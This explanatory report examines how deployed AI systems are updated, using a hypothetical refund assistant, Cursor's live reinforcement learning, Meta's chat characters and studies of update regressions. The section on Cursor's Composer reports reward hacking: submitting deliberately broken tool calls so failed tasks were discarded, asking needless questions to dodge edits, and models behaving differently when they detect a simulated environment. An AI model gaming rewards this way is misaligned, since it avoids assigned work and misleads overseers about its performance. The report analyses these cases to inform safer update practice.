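# Testing changes to AI systems that learn from users: staged trials, human evaluation and the risk of erratic updates

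## How an AI system is changed after release

Chatbots, coding assistants and automated help desks usually run on a large language model, a program that produces text by passing the words it receives through billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training and normally leave them unchanged after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Later improvements come in discrete steps, when the developer collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and releases it.

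A deployed system changes when a person, or an automatic process that a person set up, changes it. "Update" here means any such lasting change, from new weights to one added sentence of instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that revise themselves, illustrates the difference between lasting and temporary changes with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. An instruction to run the tests first is a persistent change if the system retains it for later tasks, but a temporary adjustment if it applies only to the current submission.

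A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen appliances and has a support assistant built on a language model. The shop accepts returns of unwanted goods within 30 days and refunds faulty goods for a year. On day 40, a customer writes that her kettle no longer heats. The assistant refuses a refund because the 30 days have passed. She is entitled to one, so she complains. The shop and its suppliers could make a correction in any of four places.

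### Weights, prompts, memories and settings

Changing a model's weights requires more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, describes the procedure. Engineers start from a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it on a broad set of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result is a candidate, a changed version that users do not have yet. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch.

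A weight update reaches everyone who uses the model and can shift its behaviour on any subject. Undoing it means rolling back to the previous version, which discards the good parts of the update along with the bad. Nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens to brain surgery. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty update on Friday 25 April 2025, could see by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

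Training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. A network stores old knowledge in the same weights that new training adjusts, so new learning can overwrite it, sometimes suddenly and completely. Developers limit this forgetting by mixing old training examples in with the new. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes another approach, which puts task-specific detail into the text that accompanies the model's input and uses the weights for the rest. Compared with models that learned through their weights alone, the resulting models forgot less, and their outputs differed up to 70% less from the original model's on a standard measure.

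Models that edit their own weights are still experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights rewrote some of them and gained at most 6.6 points on maths problems it had not seen. The newspaper found no independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every new version the model makes of itself.

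The system prompt is much easier to change. It is text that the operator puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, and the shop could add a line about faulty goods. Arize's *What Is Continual Learning?*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring tools, says a prompt change ships in an afternoon and reverts in minutes. OpenAI used a prompt change as a stopgap on that Sunday night in April, before the rollback began. xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok on a Monday in July 2025, and by Tuesday Fortune (2025) was reporting that users saw its answers moving to the political right.

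A prompt affects every conversation in one product but not other products built on the same model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the version of Grok xAI sells to businesses, which lacks the public bot's instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. The effects of a prompt are hard to control, though. FlowingData (2025), quoting the New York Times analysis, reports that by 11 July xAI's changes had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third.

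A third place to make changes is stored text that the system consults when it seems relevant. ChatGPT's memory, for example, keeps details about a user and applies them in that user's later chats without changing the weights. ChatGPT saves some details at the user's explicit request. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* explains that others come from "dreaming", OpenAI's name for a background process that picks useful details out of past conversations. The article also gives OpenAI's figures for factual recall, which was 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier, so a stored correction may still go unused. Users can correct or delete stored memories, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, and that deletions take time to propagate.

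Skill documents are stored text that can affect more people. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* defines a skill as an organised folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent finds and loads as needed. Our shop might keep its refund policy in one. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, a skill that an owner uploads is immediately available to everyone in the organisation and on by default. Owners can require a review before staff publish their own skills, and they can remove a skill later. Anthropic advises owners to try a skill on their own account before distributing it, but the software does not require this.

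The last place where a system can be changed is the ordinary software around the model, which controls settings such as how long the model may reason or how much of the earlier conversation it receives. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such changes to Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Users could raise it themselves, but most kept the default. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

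A setting can be put back in minutes, but a bad change can harm users for weeks before the developer knows to reverse it. Anthropic kept the lower effort default for 34 days, during which it first tried clearer notices about how to change the setting. The bug lasted 15 days, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in what users report, and each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule.

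### From a user's reaction to a changed system

Users seldom write instructions for the next version, so a person or a program has to turn their reactions into changes. Explicit feedback is what users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or the kettle owner's complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as asking the shop's assistant the same question three times, that a developer treats as a judgement even though the user may never have meant it as one.

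*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of training and release that takes about five hours. Composer is the coding model in Cursor, a code editor. Its developers track measures such as whether code the model wrote stays in the user's project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version and distils them into reward signals. The developers then calculate how to adjust all the weights, run the new version through test suites to look for significant regressions, and release it if the results are good. Users' reactions to the new version feed the next cycle. The weights still change between versions and not in the middle of a chat, but the gap between versions has shrunk from months to hours.

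Few companies work at that pace, though the tools are spreading. Inc. Russia reports that customers of the start-up Trajectory connect an openly available model to their own applications, gather data on its performance and let the platform retrain it automatically. The founders stress that people keep control of the process.

At most companies, changes still go through a support ticket and a member of staff. The stages are much the same as in the improvement cycle that Pu and colleagues describe: diagnosing a fault, proposing a revision, evaluating it and putting the accepted change in place. Someone who turns each complaint straight into a rule skips the evaluation and may skip most of the diagnosis too.

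User feedback also reflects changes made in response to earlier feedback, because users judge the version they have. In 2026, Claude Code users complained that the assistant thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and Anthropic lowered the assistant's reasoning effort. Users then complained that it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic raised the effort again.

### The kettle under three policies

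Suppose an employee of the shop responds to the complaint that evening by adding a line to the system prompt, telling the assistant to refund any customer who says a product has stopped working. The kettle owner and the next person with a faulty kettle get refunds, but so do a man who dropped his toaster and a woman whose mixer failed in its fourteenth month, neither of whom has a claim. The accounts department objects, and a week later the employee replaces the line with one that forbids refunds after day 30 without a manager's approval. The assistant is then refusing people with faulty kettles again.

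Or suppose nobody changes the assistant, and a manager refunds the kettle owner by hand and apologises. The assistant stays predictable, staff know where it goes wrong, and nobody has introduced a new fault. But the next customer whose kettle fails on day 40 gets the same refusal, and only customers who complain get refunds.

The remaining option is to test a fix before releasing it. The employee drafts a line that separates faulty goods from unwanted ones, then runs both the current version and the new one on 60 old conversations, which include accidental damage, expired guarantees and changes of mind. Two colleagues read the answers. The new version pays for the kettle but also for the dropped toaster, so the employee rewrites the line and runs the cases again. The fix goes live on the fourth day, by which time the assistant has turned away three more customers with valid claims. None of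 the 60 conversations came from someone who had received the appliance as a gift and had no order number, so the assistant mishandles the first such case.

In this report, "rehearsal" always means running a candidate change on realistic cases before users receive it. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that go on learning over time, also use the word for replaying old training examples to prevent forgetting.

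### What counts as erratic, and what as a repeated error

This report defines "erratic" so that a second person can check whether the term applies. A system is erratic over a given period to the extent that its history shows reversals, regressions and inconsistent answers. A reversal is an update that undoes an earlier one. A regression is something the old version did correctly that the new version gets wrong. An inconsistent answer is an answer to the same case that changes between versions when neither the facts nor the policy has changed. A single change from a wrong answer to a right one is a repair and does not count as erratic.

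The shop's week of hasty changes includes an example of each. Version 1 is the original assistant, version 2 has the generous rule, and version 3 has the strict one.

| Case | Correct answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle fails on day 40 | Refund | Refuses | Refunds | Refuses |
| Customer drops toaster, day 50 | Refuse | Refuses | Refunds | Refuses |
| Mixer fails in month 14 | Refuse | Refuses | Refunds | Refuses |
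| Unwanted blender, day 10 | Refund | Refunds | Refunds | Refunds |

Version 2 fixes the kettle case but causes regressions in the toaster and mixer cases. Version 3 reverses version 2, which fixes the toaster and mixer cases but causes a regression in the kettle case. Three of the four customers would have received different answers depending on the day they wrote.

Counting reversals requires a log of changes, and counting regressions requires an agreed list of right answers. Measuring inconsistency requires only a set of saved questions, so it is the only one of the three measures that works when people dispute the right answer. The New York Times used this approach when it asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. Language models can also answer the same question differently without an update, so a fair count requires running each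 case several times on every version.

Grok's behaviour in July 2025 would score as erratic on two of the three counts, whatever one's political views. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, promised to fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates (WBUR, 2025). According to The Decoder, xAI told Grok early that month to be "politically incorrect", withdrew the instruction after the bot praised Hitler, and on 15 July restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers again. That makes two reversals in under two weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead blamed the Hitler episode on a code change on 7 July that brought discarded instructions back into use by mistake for 16 hours.

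Consistency alone is a poor goal, because the right answer can change. If the shop extends its guarantee to two years, the customer with the broken mixer is owed a refund, and an assistant that still refuses is out of date. Gradual change of this kind, in users' needs or in the world, is called drift. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) object that their field has treated learning after release largely as managing context and avoiding forgetting, when the goal is for systems to become more competent as the world changes.

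A repeated error is a mistake that the system makes again, on a case of the same kind, after someone has reported it and the maintainers have had time to act. The count depends on how broadly the shop defines "the same kind", so it should choose a definition when it logs the complaint. The category "faulty goods after day 30" would also cover a broken blender, while "kettles" would not. A system that is left alone will repeat its errors, but hurried patching also produces repeated errors. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes how a team patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and then the same class of mistake comes back. This happened with the kettle owner's case in version 3. If the shop had saved her conversation and run it on each new version, it would have found the error before the next customer did.

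## The case for learning continuously from users

Running a saved conversation on each new version catches only mistakes that a customer has already encountered. People who favour continuous learning point to this limit and argue that developers cannot foresee what users will ask for or how they will react, so systems have to learn from real use. They add that delaying a fix by a week exposes another week's users to the error. Cursor, the company whose coding agent Composer can get a new version every five hours, has published a detailed account of this approach.

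### Why simulation falls short

Coding agents do much of their learning in simulation. The developer copies a software project onto a virtual machine, sets the agent a task, lets it work and scores the result. Cursor puts a lot of effort into making the simulation realistic. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Composer 2 with tools like those it would have in the product, and ran a duplicate of its production servers for the training.

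Users are hard to simulate, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their account of Composer's live training. Real programmers make vague requests, interrupt the agent halfway, change their minds and judge the results. Another language model can simulate them, but wherever it behaves unlike a real programmer, the agent learns the wrong lesson. Jackson and colleagues call the gap between training conditions and real use the train-test mismatch. Training on real sessions removes the part of this mismatch that comes from simulating users.

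A flawed simulation can also teach bad habits. In the transcript of Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. It then behaves differently than it does in the product and tries tricks that raise its score.

The longer a fault stays in a deployed system, the more often users meet it. Cursor's autocomplete system, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. If a fault appeared in one request in 100,000, users would meet it about 4,000 times a day. They would meet it about 120,000 times if a version that fixed it took a month to arrive, but only about 330 times if that version took two hours. A quick update may well not fix the fault, and a fast release process delivers new faults just as fast. Even so, waiting can hurt users, as when the kettle shop's four-day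 delay left three customers without refunds they were owed.

### How Tab learned when to stay silent

Cursor first used live training on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in which the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average,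 and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so training pushes the model to show the first and withhold the second. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things.

To raise the reward, Cursor uses policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that average over suggestions made by the current model. Once the weights change, the old suggestions no longer give the right average. Cursor then needs new "on-policy" data, meaning data from the current model, and can get it from real users only by releasing that model and recording how they respond. When the Tab team wrote, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

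By Cursor's own measurements, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Programmers benefited by having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does longer jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project, so a user's reaction is harder to interpret than a keypress. In the cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, software inside the editor records what users do with Composer's work. Cassano says the aim is to find signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. Those signs supply the rewards for each five-hour round of training, testing and release.

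Before a candidate replaces the version users have now, it must pass tests that include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. The typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and its description is much shorter. Cursor separately tests conduct, such as whether an agent starts editing code when the user has only asked a question.

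Speed matters here for the same reason as with Tab. With a five-hour cycle, nearly all the data comes from the model that Cursor is training. Training on older data makes it easier to overshoot. For example, version 1 of an agent might ask too few questions, so users reward it whenever it asks one. Version 2 then asks about the right number. If the developers keep training on version 1's data, they will keep rewarding questions, and version 3 will ask too many.

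Even fresh data is noisy, and Cursor needs a lot of it before each update. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of Cursor's training infrastructure, gives one reason in the same podcast. In simulation, developers can have a model try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which shows how good each one was given the task's difficulty. A real user gets only one attempt. If she throws the code away, the agent may have done badly, the task may have been very hard, or her plans may have changed. Developers can separate these explanations only by averaging over many users.

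Most businesses have too few conversations to use the method. Suppose one conversation in ten ends with an annoyed message, and an update cuts that rate by 3%, to 9.7 in a hundred. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, a company would need roughly 155,000 conversations with each version, which is more than our kitchen shop might have in a decade.

Live training cannot produce a good agent from nothing, because people abandon a bad agent and then there is no feedback to learn from. Cassano says Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation, and releases it to users only once the company is happy with it. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage "the cherry on top". Cassano also calls it inefficient, since expensive processors sit idle while the data comes in.

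Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test on Composer 1.5, a version introduced in February 2026 whose main improvement Cursor attributes to much more reinforcement learning (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). Live training raised the measure of edits that stay in the user's code by 2.28%. It cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency, the wait for a response, by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but across Cursor's traffic they would affect many people. The company again did its own measuring and gives no sample size, duration or margin of error. The first two measures are also similar to the user reactions used to calculate the reward, so they are good evidence that training improved what it targeted but weaker evidence that customers ended up with better software.

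### Two loopholes, and whether users expose them

Training raises whatever score the developers have chosen, and models often learn to raise it without doing the intended work. Jackson and colleagues think live training is especially prone to this reward hacking, because every piece of software between the user's reaction and the final score could contain a loophole. They describe two loopholes that Composer found.

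The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor would then discard the example and the failure would bring no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

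The other loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the score but a question could not. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Users do want some questions, because an agent that misunderstands a request can do a lot of damage. But nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing, and the share of responses containing edits began to drop sharply. The team noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

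Both loopholes resemble the zero reward Tab gets when it makes no suggestion. Cursor wants Tab to have that safe option because a programmer loses little when autocomplete stays silent. The same option let Composer avoid the work it was given. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug loses time when it replies with a needless question.

Jackson and colleagues accept that the danger is greater in live training but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, and there is no evidence outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users need their work done and react badly when the agent does not do it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

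This is a fair point about faults that users notice soon. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer can tell in that time if the agent has done nothing. She probably can't tell that the code it wrote will expose customers' passwords months later, and if she keeps the code, that looks like approval. The shop has the same problem with the man who dropped his toaster, because he is unlikely to complain about a refund he wasn't owed.

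Cursor's examples only partly support the argument. Any single clarifying question may look sensible to the person who receives it, and the team found the pattern through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the broken tool calls. They are right that climbing the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both loopholes the reward did not capture this.

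Training in simulation also has more protection against unwanted behaviour than the argument implies. While training Composer 2 in simulation, Cursor noticed that the model had begun leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to discourage such habits. With Composer 2.5, released in May, the company used AI agents as monitors to find reward hacking on artificial tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In both simulation and live use, much of the protection comes from developers watching for odd behaviour, though live use gives them more behaviour to watch.

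### Other products that train on live use

Several consumer products now learn from their users on a regular schedule. Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO's smartphones, has more than 150 million monthly users and suggests questions when someone opens it. Its developers explain in *InitGen* (2026) that they update the suggestion model every day with newly collected interactions.

*AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of the shopping site Taobao and learns from what shoppers click. In a ten-day A/B test, turning on daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. The test is useful evidence for the mismatch argument because it isolates the effect of continued learning. But the training rewarded clicks, so the test cannot show whether shoppers found better products.

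The most detailed evidence that feedback goes stale comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model on two sets of conversations, one from the latest version and the other from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent conversations scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, a measure of usage among people who use the characters at all.

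They also trained models to predict which of two replies a human annotator would prefer. A predictor trained on data up to September 2024 was right 60.8% of the time on that month's live-chat comparisons. On the batches from October, November and December, its accuracy was between 50% and 51.3%, about the same as guessing. Retraining on each new batch raised its accuracy on that batch to between 63% and 67%.

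Meta does not draw Cursor's conclusion about pace, though, and released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one a month. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, even after heavy filtering, and relied mostly on trained annotators. Each candidate had to pass automated checks and a review by people trying to provoke unsafe behaviour, and a seven-day A/B test measured its effect on engagement. Seven of the eight releases increased engagement over the version before. The exception was version 12, which had done unusually well on the predictor trained on user conversations, where its replies scored higher 70.7% of the time. On a second predictor, trained on conversations with internal testers, they scored higher only 43.7% of the time, and engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a very high score, or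 a wide gap between the two predictors, as a warning.

Cursor and Meta both learn from users and test a candidate before it replaces the incumbent, but they disagree about how quickly to repeat this cycle and how much of the judging people should do. Jackson and colleagues don't mention anyone trying out each new version of Composer, which Cursor produces every five hours. People exercise judgement earlier, when engineers choose the test cases and rewards, and later, when staff look at the charts. Cursor has required more human evaluation for a bigger release. AI Engineer, a conference series, reports that the company's practical test for the first Composer was whether its own developers would choose to work with it every day.

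### What an agent loses by not learning

A company without Cursor's traffic can still let its system learn by storing lessons as text, without changing the model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much this helps on 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and must find the right procedure in about 700 policy documents. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

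Each agent attempted every task four times, and the researchers compared three conditions. In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts. In the second condition, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, then wrote itself a short rule about what to repeat or avoid. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, as a support agent might see how a colleague resolved a ticket. It turned that correction into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and could search its rules in later conversations.

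| Model | Feedback it could remember | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had always failed in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, gained even more in absolute terms, so the memory did more than make up for a weak agent. Mistral Large's success rate also rose to 28.9% when it used the rules that Sonnet had accumulated, which suggests that a company could keep its lessons when it switches suppliers.

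The benefit appeared only on tasks the agents had already attempted. Each agent went through all 97 tasks once before starting its second round, so it reached the later tasks with lessons already stored from most of the others. Those lessons made no visible difference to its first attempts. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round with the correction memory and 6 without it, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. By the fourth round, the agent with corrections solved 23 tasks and still failed the other 74. The experiment did not test whether the agents could handle new kinds of situations. The benefit is still useful to the kettle shop, which wants to avoid failing again on a case that someone has already corrected.

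The setting also favored memory because the feedback was always right. In a real shop, some complaints come late, some are mistaken, and long periods pass with no feedback. Tablan and colleagues did not study that problem. They ran each condition only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

Stored rules can also be wrongly applied to cases that only look familiar. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large had solved at least once with no memory, it solved 10 with corrections and 11 with right-or-wrong feedback. Tablan and colleagues think losses of that size could be due to chance, but they accept that any rule general enough to be useful can also be applied in the wrong place. The two kinds of feedback differed more in how often the agent could repeat a success. After solving a task, the agent with right-or-wrong feedback solved it again on the next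 attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections and 61% for Mistral Large with no memory.

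## The case for leaving a released system unchanged

An agent that handles a refund correctly on Monday and gets the same refund wrong on Tuesday is hard to rely on, even if its average score is rising. Some regulators and developers therefore prefer to test a system, release it and then leave it unchanged. They accept that it will keep its faults, but they know what is running, and users have time to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

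### What a fixed version makes easier

A test result describes the version tested. If the kitchen shop runs 60 old conversations through its assistant in March and then changes nothing, the results still describe the assistant in June. But if an employee edits the instructions in April, nobody knows which of the 60 results still hold until someone runs the conversations again.

Faults are also easier to investigate in an unchanged system, because an engineer can rerun a customer's conversation on the same version and look for the cause. With a new version of Composer every five hours, a complaint about something it did three days ago could concern a version about 14 releases old.

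A language model's answers vary even without an update, so Xu and Wu (2026) asked each model every question 50 times in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. The OpenAI models they tested don't accept a temperature setting, which developers have used to reduce this randomness. An engineer investigating a fault in a fixed version can at least repeat a question until she knows how often the fault occurs. If the version has changed in the meantime, a different answer could come from the update or from chance.

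A fixed version also makes it clearer who is responsible. The shop knows who approved the assistant and which conversations that person checked, so it can find out why nobody caught the kettle problem. When a system learns automatically from thousands of users, a fault may come from a combination of reactions that no employee looked at. The shop still owes the customer her refund, but it will have more trouble working out what to fix.

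### When a more accurate model makes a worse team

People who use a system for months learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She still trusts it on these patients and makes wrong decisions about some of them.

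Bansal and colleagues, a team from Microsoft Research and two universities, proposed a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves what already worked:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 80 of 100 test cases correctly. An update fixes 13 of the 20 errors but breaks 8 of the 80 correct answers. Accuracy rises to 85%, and C, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, is 72/80, or 0.9. C would be 1 if the update broke no correct answers.

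The score can be very high even in the doctor's situation. The new version makes two errors per 100 patients, so even if both are new, C is 93/95, or about 0.98. But both errors fall on patients whose predictions she has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define "local" compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever a particular user trusts the old one and the old one is right. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so in practice they have to use the overall score.

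The researchers hired online workers to play a game that tested whether incompatible updates hurt. In each of 150 rounds, a player decided whether an object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead pass up the money and get a certain answer. Always accepting would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square.

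Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might still fail on small blue squares but now get the large ones right. These players did better than they would have without an update. In another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had judged correctly before. Those players earned less than players whose Marvin never changed, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their results eventually stabilized again.

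This result depended heavily on the payments. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Trusting Marvin once when it was wrong cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose these amounts to imitate high-stakes work such as medicine. With smaller penalties for mistakes, the more accurate model might well have earned players more.

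The experiment also found that a compatible update beat no update, which weakens the case for changing nothing. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* accordingly recommends judging updates by how well people and the system perform together. But updates are not automatically compatible. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 cases instead of 200, it ranked patients' risk better overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40.

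They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty:

L<sub>c</sub> = L + λD

Here L is the usual penalty for errors, D is the penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much those cases matter. Raising λ at first made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only a little, but raising it further reduced accuracy more.

### Regressions between language models

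The same problem appears in much newer and larger models. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found no false changes.

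| Update | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
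| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Both updates made some answers worse on every test, including those where the average rose. Waiting for the second update would have spared users some of this. A developer who moved straight from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol would have seen 5% of the mathematics questions get reliably worse. One who took both updates would have seen 6% get reliably worse after the first and 15% after the second. The figure for the direct move is lower because the second update reversed some of the first's changes.

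Answers to routine requests probably change less than these figures suggest, since Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Some of the damage was also superficial, as the 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A person might never notice such differences, but they could break a program that expects answers in an exact format.

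Developers also cannot easily predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of such failures in smaller, openly available models. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey. No single sign worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old model, which requires keeping it available.

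Going back to an old version also causes regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompting method, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

### Locked medical devices and pinned models

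By 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had mostly cleared machine-learning software with "locked" algorithms. A manufacturer that wanted to change one would probably need another review. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, published that year, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A language model that varies its answers to the same input would not meet this definition, even if nobody ever updated it.

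The FDA did not regard locking as ideal. In the same document, it describes learning from real use as one of the technology's greatest benefits and proposes a way to approve some planned changes in advance. Feng (2020) explains in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* that the existing policy was a problem because a locked algorithm can lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change.

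Companies that build products on someone else's language model can get something similar by "pinning" it, which means naming an exact version in every request. Anthropic has recommended this for products in use because it keeps behaviour consistent, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns that behaviour changes from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing version's name. Anthropic can still change the software around the model, such as safety filters, and this occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. Pinning also doesn't prevent staff at the company building the product from editing the prompt.

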